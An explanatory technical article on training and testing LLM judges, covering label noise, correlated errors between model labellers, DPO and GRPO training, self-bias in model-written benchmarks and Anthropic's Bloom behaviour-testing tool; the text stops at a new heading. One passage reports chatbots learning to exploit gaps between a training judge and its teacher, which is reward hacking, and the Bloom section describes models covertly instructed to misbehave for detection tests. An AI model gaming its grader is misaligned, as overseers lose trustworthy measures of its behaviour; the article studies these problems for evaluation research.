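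Judges also made some correct choices for the wrong reasons. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations of six judges to check whether each judge had used the intended criterion. Counting a choice as correct only if it had lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and the problem was largest for completeness and conciseness. This figure is approximate because GPT-4o may have misread some explanations. Giving judges only the relevant criterion instead of the full ordered list of criteria helped a little, but they still often changed their choice when the answers were swapped.

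These scores date from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. Newer tests cover related skills. One of them, *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), has 3,808 examples in which an AI system calls software tools in steps that depend on one another. The judges became less reliable as the tasks got harder, and showing them the correct solution had mixed effects.

Developers can also apply the order of criteria outside the judge. Xu and colleagues tested this with RAGAS, a tool that scores each answer separately on each criterion, and used the scores to pick the winner. This method picked the correct refusal 60% of the time, more often than any of the 20 judges and general models they compared. However, it got only about 23% of the completeness pairs right, so each step still needs a judge that can apply its criterion.

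## Labelling the examples and training the judge

A judge learns how to apply a criterion from the scores attached to its training examples, so the developer has to decide where those scores come from. If a generator is asked for a reply that deserves a 2 but writes one that deserves a 4, the developer can keep the 2 as the label or have the reply graded and use that score instead.

### Keeping the target score or grading again

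Prometheus was trained on target scores and Flow Judge on new grades. Regrading can correct the label of a reply that missed its target, but it can also replace a correct label with a wrong one. If the generator leaves out the sale clause on purpose, a target score of 2 is right even if every available model would miss the omission and give the reply a 5.

The score an answer was written to earn often differs from the grade it later gets. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers that it had written to a target score, its grades correlated with the targets at only 0.74. On three other test sets, GPT-4's grades from separate runs correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.95, so random variation probably explains only part of the gap. These figures compare GPT-4 only with itself, so they can't show which label was right more often.

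Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, made test data for judges by instructing a customer-service assistant to perform badly, acceptably or well on a criterion such as friendliness. Of two conversations about the same task, they labelled as better the one in which the assistant had been told to perform better. To check these labels, they had three people compare each of 150 pairs. The majority agreed with the label 73.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

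Two small judge models then checked the pairs, and either could reject a pair. The first rejected 36, of which 22 had wrong labels. The second rejected ten more, but eight of those had correct labels. Of the 104 pairs that passed both checks, 84.6% had correct labels, which left 16 of the original 40 wrong labels. The second judge had also written the assistant's instructions, so it was a poor independent check, but ten rejections are too few to show why it added so little. Rejected cases got up to two new attempts, and the share that passed fell from 68% on the first attempt to 36% on the third. People checked only first attempts, so the labels on the harder cases that needed more attempts may be worse.

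### What agreement between two labellers is worth

Flow AI combined the grades of its two labellers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a 5-point scale, a developer can combine a 3 and a 4 but discard an example graded 1 and 5. On a pass/fail scale, every disagreement is between opposite grades, so discarding opposite grades leaves only the examples both models agree on.

The value of that agreement depends on whether the labellers make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong about a share p of the replies, and their errors have correlation ρ. Then both are wrong about p² + ρp(1 − p) of the replies. The table shows the result for 1,000 replies when each labeller is wrong 15% of the time.

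| | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 722 | 786 |
| Both wrong | 23 | 86 |
| Disagree, so the reply is dropped | 255 | 128 |
| Agreement | 74.5% | 87.3% |
| Wrong labels among the replies kept | 3.0% | 9.9% |

With correlated errors, the labellers agree more often, but the labels they agree on are three times as likely to be wrong. The filter still helps, since a single labeller would leave 15% of the labels wrong. But the agreement rate can make the remaining labels look much more accurate than they are. A developer who saw 87.3% agreement and assumed independent errors would calculate that each labeller was wrong 6.8% of the time, and that 0.5% of the remaining labels were wrong. The true share of wrong labels among those remaining would be about 18 times as high.

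Models share many of their errors, partly because some replies are hard to grade. Suppose 750 of the replies are easy, with each labeller wrong about 5% of them, and 250 are hard, with each wrong about 45%. The overall error rate is still 15%. Even if the errors are independent within each group, the filter keeps 91% of the easy replies but only half of the hard ones, so the judge trains on fewer hard examples. Of the hard replies it does train on, 40% have the wrong label.

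Adding more labellers doesn't solve this if they all have the same blind spot. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that methods which treat their votes as independent can give a wrong label a probability close to 1. If labellers are right 85% of the time and independent, each vote for a label multiplies the odds that it is correct by 0.85/0.15, or 5.7, and three votes multiply them by about 180. But if all three labellers overlook a missing sale clause, they would pass the reply whether or not the clause was there, so their votes provide no evidence about the omission and the odds should stay the same.

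Their method accounts for the possibility that labellers agree because the label is correct or because they share a bias. It then accepts the label, asks for another check, gets a new label or sends the case to an arbiter. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, the method reduced the combined cost of checks and mistakes by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that estimated correctness and bias separately. The gain is modest, and the proof that the method makes the best choices assumes that the developer already knows how biased the labellers are.

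Labelling is much easier with a reference answer, but the shop rarely has one. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), where the task was to compare answers with a known correct answer, model-written labels matched human labels on 97.5% of 3,212 items.

Claude had written examples for every score on each rubric, but Flow AI still had to balance the scores afterwards, so many answers probably didn't match the scores they were written for. Balancing can increase the share of wrong labels. Suppose a labeller grades 900 good replies and 100 bad ones, wrongly failing 5% of the good replies and passing 10% of the bad ones. Only 5.5% of the labels are wrong overall, but 45 of the 135 "fail" labels are. If the developer balances the set by keeping only 135 of the replies labelled "pass", about 17% of the remaining labels are wrong. A developer who can check only a few labels by hand should therefore start with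 the rarest score.

### Where the training signal comes from

Many judges learn from a teacher, a stronger model whose labels or critiques they imitate. A judge trained this way can pick up the teacher's blind spots unless some of the training signal comes from elsewhere. The table compares five judges on this point.

| Judge | What it learns to produce | Signal from outside the teacher |
|---|---|---|
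| Prometheus | GPT-4's critique, then the target score | None in the labels, though people wrote the 50 seed rubrics |
| Flow Judge | A critique, then the score that two models settled on | None beyond the two models' checks on each other and human reviews of samples |
| Selene Mini | A critique that supports the known verdict, rather than one that supports a wrong verdict | Labels from 16 public datasets, some of them human |
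| FARE | Its own critiques that reached the known verdict | Answer keys, errors planted by a program, and existing labels, some of them human |
| J1 | Any reasoning that leads to the known verdict | Answer keys for 5,000 maths pairs; for the other 17,000, only the way the pair was made |

### Why the critique comes before the score

Prometheus and Flow Judge both use supervised fine-tuning, in which the judge learns to reproduce a finished critique and score, one token at a time. Training minimises −Σ log p(token), where p is the probability the judge assigns to each correct token, given the example and the preceding tokens. Putting the critique first lets the score depend on the faults that the critique lists, whereas a critique written after the score could only justify a score already given.

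To test whether the critiques help, Kim and colleagues trained a version of the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus on scores alone. Its correlation with the target scores in their own test set fell from 0.860 to 0.668. On Vicuna Bench, a set of chatbot questions with answers from other models, its correlation with GPT-4's grades fell only from 0.457 to 0.413. The critiques helped on both tests, but much more on examples made by the same process as the training data. Prometheus may have partly learned from them how GPT-4 writes when it aims for a particular score.

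Newer judges don't always need to write a critique. When Xu and colleagues told FARE to give only its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter version's average score on five tests of choosing between two answers rose from 66.0% to 69.2%. The 20-billion-parameter version stayed at about 72% on those tests, but its score for finding the faulty step in a maths solution fell from 84.4% to 73.3%. The larger version was built on a model that normally reasons before answering, and the researchers suspect that skipping the reasoning caused the drop. Critiques may therefore matter most when a judge has to work through a problem. A shop may also want them so its staff can see why a reply failed.

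A critique might have 100 tokens and the score only one, so supervised fine-tuning mostly teaches the judge to imitate the critique's wording, including any bias in it. Some developers compensate by mixing in examples with a verdict and no critique. These make up 30% of the training data for Selene Mini, 40% for the smaller FARE judge and 60% for the larger one.

### Learning from a good and a bad critique

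Supervised fine-tuning trains the judge only on what to write. *Atla Selene Mini* also trains it on what to avoid, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). The developers started with 577,000 examples that already had verdicts. For each example, a model wrote two critiques, one arguing for the known verdict and one for a wrong verdict. On a 5-point scale, the wrong score was at least two points away from the right one.

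For each pair of critiques, training minimises this loss:

L = −log σ(β(Δ₁ − Δ₂)) − α log p₁

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes since the start of training in the log-probabilities of the good and the bad critique, each including its verdict. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the difference counts. The first term rewards a wider gap between Δ₁ and Δ₂, but that gap could widen even if both critiques became less likely, as long as the bad one fell faster. The second term counters this by rewarding a higher probability for the good critique, p₁. Atla gave this term a weight (α) of 1.

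The model that wrote the critiques was given a verdict to argue for, but the critique conflicted with the verdict in 0.8% of the good examples and 23.7% of the bad ones, perhaps because a clearly wrong verdict is harder to defend. Atla used another prompted model to find the good examples with this conflict and removed them. The finished judge contradicted itself in only about 0.1% of 3,000 test evaluations.

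This filter checks only that a critique matches its verdict, so a persuasive critique of a wrongly labelled example would pass. Because of the two-point gap between scores, the judge also never directly compares neighbouring scores. For the reply about the coat, it might learn to tell a 5 from a 2 but get little practice telling a 5 from a 4, where the difference is one minor detail.

### Keeping the judge's own correct verdicts

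A teacher's critiques may also rely on knowledge or reasoning that a small judge doesn't have. Xu and colleagues therefore trained FARE mostly on its own critiques, using rejection sampling, which is similar to the method in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. The judge graded each example four times, and the researchers kept one response whose verdict matched the known one. If none matched, they dropped the example. They fine-tuned the judge on the kept responses, then repeated the process with a new batch.

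The batches held 50,000 examples for the smaller judge and 250,000 for the larger one. The researchers first trained the smaller judge on responses from a teacher model, Qwen2.5-32B.

As in the earlier method, most examples that fall in a blind spot drop out. If the judge notices a missing sale clause only 5% of the time, there is an 81% chance that all four attempts miss it. Each example appears in only one batch, so it doesn't return after the judge has improved. A correct label from outside the teacher therefore doesn't help if the judge can't reach that verdict itself.

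The method also checks only the verdict. A judge that guesses between two answers has a 94% chance of being right at least once in four attempts, so the researchers may keep a critique that reaches the right verdict through wrong reasoning.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

J1 also learns from its own reasoning, but through reinforcement learning, which uses the failed attempts too. Whitehouse and colleagues had the judge assess each pair of answers several times, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Their training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the average for its group. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so training makes the reasoning in those two more likely and that in the other six less likely. If all eight are wrong, no attempt beats the average and the judge learns nothing from the pair, so reinforcement learning has the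 same difficulty with blind spots as rejection sampling.

J1's gain over preference optimisation was larger for the small judge. Its training pairs came from EvalPlanner, a judge that had learned from them through two rounds of DPO. On a benchmark that combines human preferences with questions that have checkable answers, J1 scored 59.8% to EvalPlanner's 54.1% with 8 billion parameters, and 69.6% to 67.9% with 70 billion. On RewardBench, the larger EvalPlanner scored slightly higher, with 93.8% to J1's 93.3%. *JudgePanel* (2026) notes that J1's code and trained models have not been released, which makes these results harder to check.

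Whitehouse and colleagues also tried to stop the judge from favouring an answer because of its position. In one version, the judge earned a reward only if it picked the better answer in both orders. On the questions with checkable answers, this raised the share of pairs that the smaller judge got right in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%. Another version scored each answer separately from 0 to 10 and earned a reward if the better answer got the higher score. It ranked 53.8% of the pairs correctly and gave both answers the same score in 9.4%.

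The shop could use this last approach to train a judge for single replies without collecting any scores. But the reward depends only on the order of the two scores, so 9 and 8 get the same reward as 3 and 1. The judge therefore doesn't learn what a 3 means in the shop's rubric, and the shop would still need scored examples to set a pass mark.

The later *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) also trains a judge to score single answers, but its reward comes from existing preference data instead of labels from a frontier model. It alternates between training a model that writes rubrics and training the judge that applies them. The judge is rewarded for scoring the preferred answer above the other answer's average score. If the people who gave those preferences noticed missing conditions, their choices could teach the judge to notice them too.

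A judge can reach the correct verdict for a bad reason. One critique might reject a reply because the refund it promises contradicts the policy, and another because the reply sounds cold, yet both would earn a reward of 1. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) addresses this by also using written explanations of why one answer is better. These can show the judge which criterion decided the comparison, if whoever wrote them identified the right one.

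Training a judge with reinforcement learning doesn't by itself provide a signal from outside the teacher. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. It trained smaller judges to imitate that model's reasoning and verdicts, then used the model's labels again as the target for GRPO. It also used judges to train chatbots. When the training judge was a conventional one, which doesn't reason at length before scoring, the chatbots' scores from that judge kept rising while their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. The chatbots had evidently learned to exploit differences between the judge and its teacher. Comparing the two sets of scores could reveal those differences, but not a fault that both models overlooked.

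## Scores on tests written by the same models

When the labeller's verdicts also serve as the answer key, a judge gets credit for repeating the labeller's mistakes and loses points for avoiding them. Wrong labels can therefore raise or lower a judge's score.

### When wrong labels raise a score

For pass/fail verdicts, the effect depends on three shares of the test items: L, where the label is wrong; J, where the judge is wrong; and B, where both are wrong. With only two possible verdicts, a wrong judge and a wrong label always match. The measured accuracy is therefore the share where both are right, 1 − L − J + B, plus the share where both are wrong:

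measured accuracy = 1 − L − J + 2B

The true accuracy is 1 − J, so the test overstates it by 2B − L. The table applies this to three judges and a test with 10% wrong labels.

| Judge | Judge wrong (J) | Both wrong (B) | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats most of the labeller's errors | 15% | 8% | 85% | 91% |
| Makes unrelated errors | 15% | 1.5% | 85% | 78% |
| Makes no errors | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% |

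The first judge scores higher than the perfect one. A judge's score is inflated whenever it repeats more than half of the labeller's errors, and training a judge on the labeller's verdicts pushes it toward repeating them. A developer who sees only the 91% can't tell whether this has happened, because a judge that is wrong 9% of the time would also score 91% against perfect labels.

On a 5-point scale, the judge and the label can both be wrong and still disagree, so the judge gets credit for a wrong score only if it matches the label. The formula's J and B also leave out untested errors.

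### Prometheus on its own test and on others

The table shows how closely five judges' scores correlated with the reference scores on four tests. On Prometheus's own test, GPT-4 was told to write each answer to earn a particular score, and that score was the reference. On the other three, chatbots answered normally and GPT-4's grades were the reference, so for those tests GPT-4's row shows how well it agrees with itself.

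| Judge | Prometheus's test, unseen rubrics | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 13B, untrained | 0.450 | 0.211 | −0.020 | 0.265 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.860 | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.467 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B, trained on FLASK data | 0.454 | 0.307 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.563 | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.422 |
| GPT-4 | 0.743 | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.835 |

Prometheus beat GPT-4 on its own test, but its correlation fell by almost half on the others. Shared errors could produce this pattern, since Prometheus learned from labels made the same way as those in its test. Kim and colleagues say that a judge trained on such data should naturally beat GPT-4 on it.

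Shared errors seem to be only part of the explanation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and the untrained Llama model also did worse on the outside tests, although neither had trained on Prometheus's data. Training raised the correlation by 0.41 on Prometheus's own test and by 0.20 to 0.49 on the others, so much of what the judge learned carried over. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the requests, which are long and detailed in their data but short in the outside tests.

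The judge trained on FLASK data also did better on the test that matched its training data. It was trained on 30,000 examples but only 12 broad rubrics. It beat Prometheus on FLASK but did no better than the untrained model on Prometheus's test. A judge may simply do best on the kinds of request, answer and rubric it has trained on.

Another experiment raises doubts about what Prometheus's test measures. A 7-billion-parameter version that received no rubrics still reached correlations of 0.837 on the seen rubrics and 0.745 on the unseen ones, matching GPT-4, which did have the rubrics. On Vicuna Bench, leaving out the rubrics lowered the correlation from 0.457 to 0.355. Even without knowing the criterion, the judge could evidently recognise many of the answers that GPT-4 had deliberately made worse. The reference answers helped, since leaving them out instead of the rubrics lowered the correlation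 on unseen rubrics from 0.847 to 0.626.

### Flow Judge before and after training

Flow AI built Flow Judge from Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, and tested both models on its own data and on public datasets. It appears to count "pass" as the positive verdict in its F1 scores, so recall is the share of sound answers that the judge passes. The last column is calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy. The calculation for the summaries and data-to-text rows assumes that the untrained model passed almost everything, as its recall of 1.000 and low precision suggest.

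| Test | F1 before training | F1 after training | Sound answers passed | Faulty answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow AI's own pass/fail test | 0.813 | 0.955 | 100% → 97% | unknown → at least 86% |
| HaluEval | 0.812 | 0.859 | 91% → 90% | 66% → 81% |
| Covid-QA | 0.752 | 0.818 | 96% → 88% | 40% → 73% |
| PubMedQA | 0.764 | 0.728 | 99% → 62% | 41% → 91% |
| RAGTruth, question answering | 0.884 | 0.894 | 96% → 96% | 1% → 13% |
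| RAGTruth, summaries | 0.874 | 0.835 | 100% → 84% | about 0% → 43% |
| RAGTruth, data-to-text | 0.525 | 0.341 | 100% → 25% | about 0% → 88% |

Training raised F1 a lot on the company's own test, somewhat on HaluEval and Covid-QA, and hardly at all on RAGTruth's questions, and lowered it on the other three tests. However, this version of F1 doesn't directly count the faulty answers a judge catches. On PubMedQA, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 76.7% while F1 fell, because the judge had become much stricter. Balanced accuracy, the average of the last two columns, rose by roughly 6 to 13 percentage points on all six outside tests.

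Flow Judge's F1 of 0.894 on the RAGTruth questions is slightly worse than it would have scored by passing every answer. About 82% of the answers are sound, so that approach would score 0.902. Flow Judge caught about one in eight of the faulty answers, compared with at least 86% on the company's own test. A shop that relied on the company's test would expect far better protection from unsupported promises than it might get.

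Flow AI attributes the weak results to the gaps in its training data and to the quantitative reasoning that some questions require. It used both its own test and the outside tests to choose which saved version of the judge to release, so all the figures may be slightly too high.

Flow AI's graded tests suggest that the match between a judge and its particular generator may matter less than it seems. On the 5-point test, training raised Flow Judge's correlation from 0.808 to 0.919. Prometheus 2, a successor to Prometheus, scored 0.910 on the same test, though it hadn't trained on any of Flow AI's examples. On Prometheus's test, Flow Judge reached 0.787, compared with 0.710 for its base model and 0.878 for Prometheus 2, which also received reference answers. Skill at grading one synthetic dataset evidently carries over to another. But both datasets contain answers written to specification rather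 than ordinary mistakes.

### How to separate the causes

When these judges moved to outside tests, the topics, formats and kinds of error all changed at once, and usually the source of the labels did too. To find out how much of the drop comes from shared errors, a developer would have to vary the replies and the labels separately. The shop could test its judge on synthetic replies and on real ones from its assistant, with the same share of faulty replies in each set. The models that labelled the training data would then label every reply, and so would a human expert. The numbers below are invented to show how to read the results.

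| Judge's accuracy | Labels from the models | Labels from an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic replies | 91% | 85% |
| Real replies | 80% | 76% |

In the top row, only the labels change, so the drop of 6 percentage points is the inflation from shared errors, 2B − L. In the right-hand column, the expert supplies all the labels and only the replies change, so the 9-point drop comes from their content and form. A developer who compared only the top left and bottom right cells would see a 15-point drop and might blame all of it on shared errors. Running an unrelated judge on the same four cells would show whether the real replies are harder for any judge.

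Neither team published such a comparison. Kim and colleagues came closest by having people score a small sample that included some items from their own test.

### Tests against human graders

In that sample, crowdworkers scored 45 answers, each with its own rubric. Their scores correlated at 0.897 with Prometheus's, 0.882 with GPT-4's and 0.392 with GPT-3.5 Turbo's. With only 45 answers, the 95% confidence interval for Prometheus runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, so its lead over GPT-4 means little. The sample also left out maths and coding, where Kim and colleagues expected GPT-4 to be hard to beat. The workers preferred Prometheus's critiques to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time. They rejected Prometheus's critiques mainly for being too harsh, and GPT-4's often for being too general.

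Training helped less on two larger sets of human preferences. It raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 73.8% to 79.2% on HHH Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and from 52.3% to 57.7% on human comparisons of MT Bench answers, which allowed ties. GPT-4 scored 88.7% and 63.9%, respectively. The judges had no reference answers in these tests, and people supplied the labels, so the gains of about 5 points can't come from repeating GPT-4's errors.

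*Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test against experts, from a Russian-language project called POLLUX. Experts wrote 2,100 requests, then graded seven chatbots' answers on detailed criteria, nearly all scored from 0 to 2. The grading took over 24,000 hours and cost about $262,000.

The researchers trained two judges entirely on synthetic data. Three models wrote 78,000 requests, of which 26,000 remained after filtering. Fifteen open models answered them, and DeepSeek-R1 supplied the scores and critiques. The table shows how the judges compared with the experts on kinds of task absent from the training data.

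| Judge | Rank correlation with experts | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| POLLUX 7B | 0.619 | 0.489 |
| POLLUX 32B | 0.627 | 0.483 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 0.647 | 0.356 |
| GPT-4o | 0.674 | 0.335 |

The trained judges ranked answers almost as well as their teacher, but their scores were further from the experts'. The experts gave an average of 1.40 points, the trained judges about 1.18 and DeepSeek-R1 1.84. The judges may score low because DeepSeek-R1 most often gave a 1 in the training labels. Anyone setting a pass mark would have to adjust for the low scores, even if they were satisfied with the ranking.

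All four judges also ranked T-pro, a Russian model, too high on average score. The experts placed it sixth of the seven chatbots, but DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o placed it first, and both trained judges placed it second. The larger trained judge was built on T-pro, which might have biased it in T-pro's favour, but that wouldn't explain the other three rankings. The chatbots' average scores were close together, so small errors could change their order. Even so, a developer who checked the trained judges against DeepSeek-R1's scores would have concluded that they were nearly right about T-pro.

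An outside test can also make a judge look worse than it is. Scores from M-Prometheus, a multilingual relative of Prometheus, had a correlation of only 0.019 with the experts' scores. Its average score was 3.46, although nearly all the scales stopped at 2. It had apparently kept using its usual 5-point scale, so the low correlation may reflect that mismatch more than its ability to grade Russian text.

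### Models that write the tests they take

Developers also use models to write whole benchmarks, and sometimes test a model on questions it wrote itself. Experiments with these benchmarks measure how well a model answers questions rather than how well it judges, but they let researchers study the effects of the questions and the labels separately.

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write benchmarks and then take them. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. They defined self-bias as this ratio on the model's own benchmark minus the ratio on a human-written one. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. In maths, a model of average ability would appear about 10% better than average on its own benchmark.

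The researchers then tested three possible causes one at a time.

| What the model supplied | Self-bias in maths | Self-bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Only the labels, for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Only the choice of questions, reworded and labelled by another model | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only the wording of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong labels were the largest cause, accounting for 67% of the combined effect in maths and 80% in language understanding. This fits the inflation formula, because a model taking a test it labelled tends to repeat its own mistakes, so B is close to L. The estimate for the choice of questions is less certain, because OpenAI's o3-mini stood in for the human annotators. The human benchmarks were also an imperfect baseline, since some models had probably been trained on their questions.

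Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias by having the models pool their topics, reword each other's questions and check each other's labels. In maths, these steps lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the benchmarks of several models lowered it to 0.022, and weighting them lowered it to 0.014. The results' correlation with the human benchmark also rose from 0.79 to 0.94.

The weighting favours benchmarks whose results agree with the combined result. That works well when the models have different faults, but it can't remove a fault they share. If only one model's test included missing sale clauses, its results might differ from the rest, and that could lower the test's weight.

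### Writing and grading the same test

When a task has no fixed answer key, a model may both write the test and grade it. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages, including Bemba and Aymara, for which models have relatively little training data. All three models translated every text into English. Each model then graded the translations of the texts it had written, and on average it ranked its own translations first.

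The researchers also scored the translations with an independent metric, to separate the effect of writing the tests from the effect of grading the translations. The table shows how many places out of three each model gained on its own test, compared with its average rank on the other models' tests.

| Model | Wrote the test | Wrote and graded the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
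| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Writing the test gave each model an advantage, and grading it too increased that advantage, especially for Claude. But the full comparison uses the other two models as the standard, so it shows that a model favours itself relative to them, not how far its grades are from human judgment.

The bias was much smaller, at most 0.15 places in either direction, when the models wrote their texts in English and then translated them into Bemba or Aymara. In the less familiar languages, the models' writing was narrow and repetitive. About 22% of Gemini's texts contained at least ten repeated four-word sequences, and a model translated its own garbled text better than its rivals did. The advantage from writing the test was smaller on the 50 most varied texts of each 200 than on the 50 most repetitive. GPT-4.1's advantage fell from 0.30 to 0.20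 places, and Claude's disappeared.

The bias can persist in English. When the models wrote and graded tests of general chatbot questions, GPT-4.1 gained about 0.2 places whether the questions were in English, Korean or Bemba. Gemini's gain was close to zero in English and 0.39 places in Bemba.

The models also wrote texts that were easier to translate when Xu and colleagues asked for a text and its translation together than when they asked for the text alone. Gemini's average error score in Bemba was 2.73 for texts written with their translations and 8.49 for texts written alone. Flow Judge's generator also wrote inputs and answers together, so it may have avoided situations it couldn't handle well. Those situations would then be missing from both the training set and the test.

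### Bloom

Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source tool from Anthropic that turns a description of a behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions, into a test for it. It works in four stages. A model first works out what the description means, then invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour. Next, a model plays the user and any software tools in a conversation with the system under test. Finally, a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

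The researchers checked the judge by scoring 40 conversations by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and comparing their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The researchers say these two probably did best partly because the team had refined the prompts by studying the two models' mistakes. The team scored the 40 conversations only after finishing the prompts, which makes the check fairer, but other models might also have improved with prompts adapted to them.

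Agreement was best at the low and high ends of the scale, where it matters most for deciding whether a conversation passes the threshold of 7. The researchers found no consistent pattern in the strong disagreements between Opus and the people. Some of these conversations were highly technical, and others contained borderline behaviour that could be read in different ways. But the sample had only three or four conversations per behaviour, too few to reveal a blind spot for any one behaviour.

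In another check, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to behave in ten unusual ways, and Bloom distinguished nine of these altered models from the unaltered versions. The exception was self-promotion, which the unaltered model turned out to show about as often. Because they had written the instructions, the researchers had reason to expect a difference without relying on another model's label. But models told to behave oddly may be easier to detect than models that develop a fault in ordinary training.

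The result also depended on which model ran the conversations, even with the same scenarios and judge. One altered model was supposed to become more and more enthusiastic. With Opus 4.1 running the conversations, its average score was about six points higher than the unaltered model's. GPT-5 rarely brought out the behaviour, so the difference was only about one point, and even a perfect judge could not have corrected that result from the same conversations.

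## Why different models make the same mistakes

A test labelled by a model inflates a judge's score when the judge repeats more than half of the labeller's mistakes. Taking the labels from another company's model prevents this only if the two models fail on different items. Researchers have compared the mistakes of hundreds of models and found that even models from rival companies often fail on the same items.

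### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of pass/fail verdicts, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. Error consistency, a measure that researchers first used to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this in the same way as Cohen's kappa:

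k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Observed agreement is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies. A k of 0 means the mistakes overlap as much as they would by chance, and a k of 1 means the models fail on exactly the same items. When two models have the same error rate, k equals the error correlation ρ. The table shows three invented pairs of models grading 100 replies.

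| Accuracy of each model | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81 | 1 | 82% | 0 |
| 90% | 84 | 4 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 48 | 28 | 76% | 0.50 |

The last pair agrees least often but has the most closely related mistakes.

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, such as scores of 5 and 3 for a reply that deserves a 2. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore propose chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It uses the same formula with two new definitions:

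observed = average over all questions of Σ p₁(o)p₂(o)

expected = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, and the sum runs over a question's n options. The models' average probabilities for the correct option are m₁ and m₂.

Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions, and each assigns all its probability to one option every time. Each gets 60 right, and they both get the same 25 wrong. Error consistency is 0.38 whichever wrong answers they choose. CAPA is 0.49 if they choose the same wrong answer on all 25 questions, and 0.15 if they do so on only five.

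CAPA calculates chance agreement as if wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options, but nearly every model is prone to picking certain ones. Tieman and Markou (2026) account for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by estimating chance agreement from the wrong answers other models gave to the same questions.

These measures all need correct labels, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes a way to detect some shared mistakes without them. The method shows each model a claim and its opposite separately. If two models each accept both statements, they share a mistake, because one of the statements must be false. After the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their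 written verdicts.

The shop could ask two models whether a reply states every relevant condition and, separately, whether it omits one. If both models overlook the sale clause, they will probably answer yes to the first question and no to the second. These answers are consistent, so the check doesn't reveal that the clause was overlooked.

### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. The Hugging Face leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% of the time on Helm. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong options, they would have matched 13% and 33%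 of the time.

On Hugging Face, a shared developer added an estimated 6.6 percentage points to these rates, and a shared architecture added 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while accuracy mattered much more. Two Helm models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average models.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so similarities between models from the same developer could not explain the trend. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, which suggests that difficulty explains little of the trend.

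A faulty answer key could create the same pattern. If the key is wrong, two models that answer correctly appear to share a mistake. Such questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve. One test of numerical estimation suggests that faulty keys are not the main cause. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. Their average errors on each item had a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error by only 5.3%. The questions also weren't multiple choice, so a tempting wrong option can't explain the result.

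### What this does to a judge's scores

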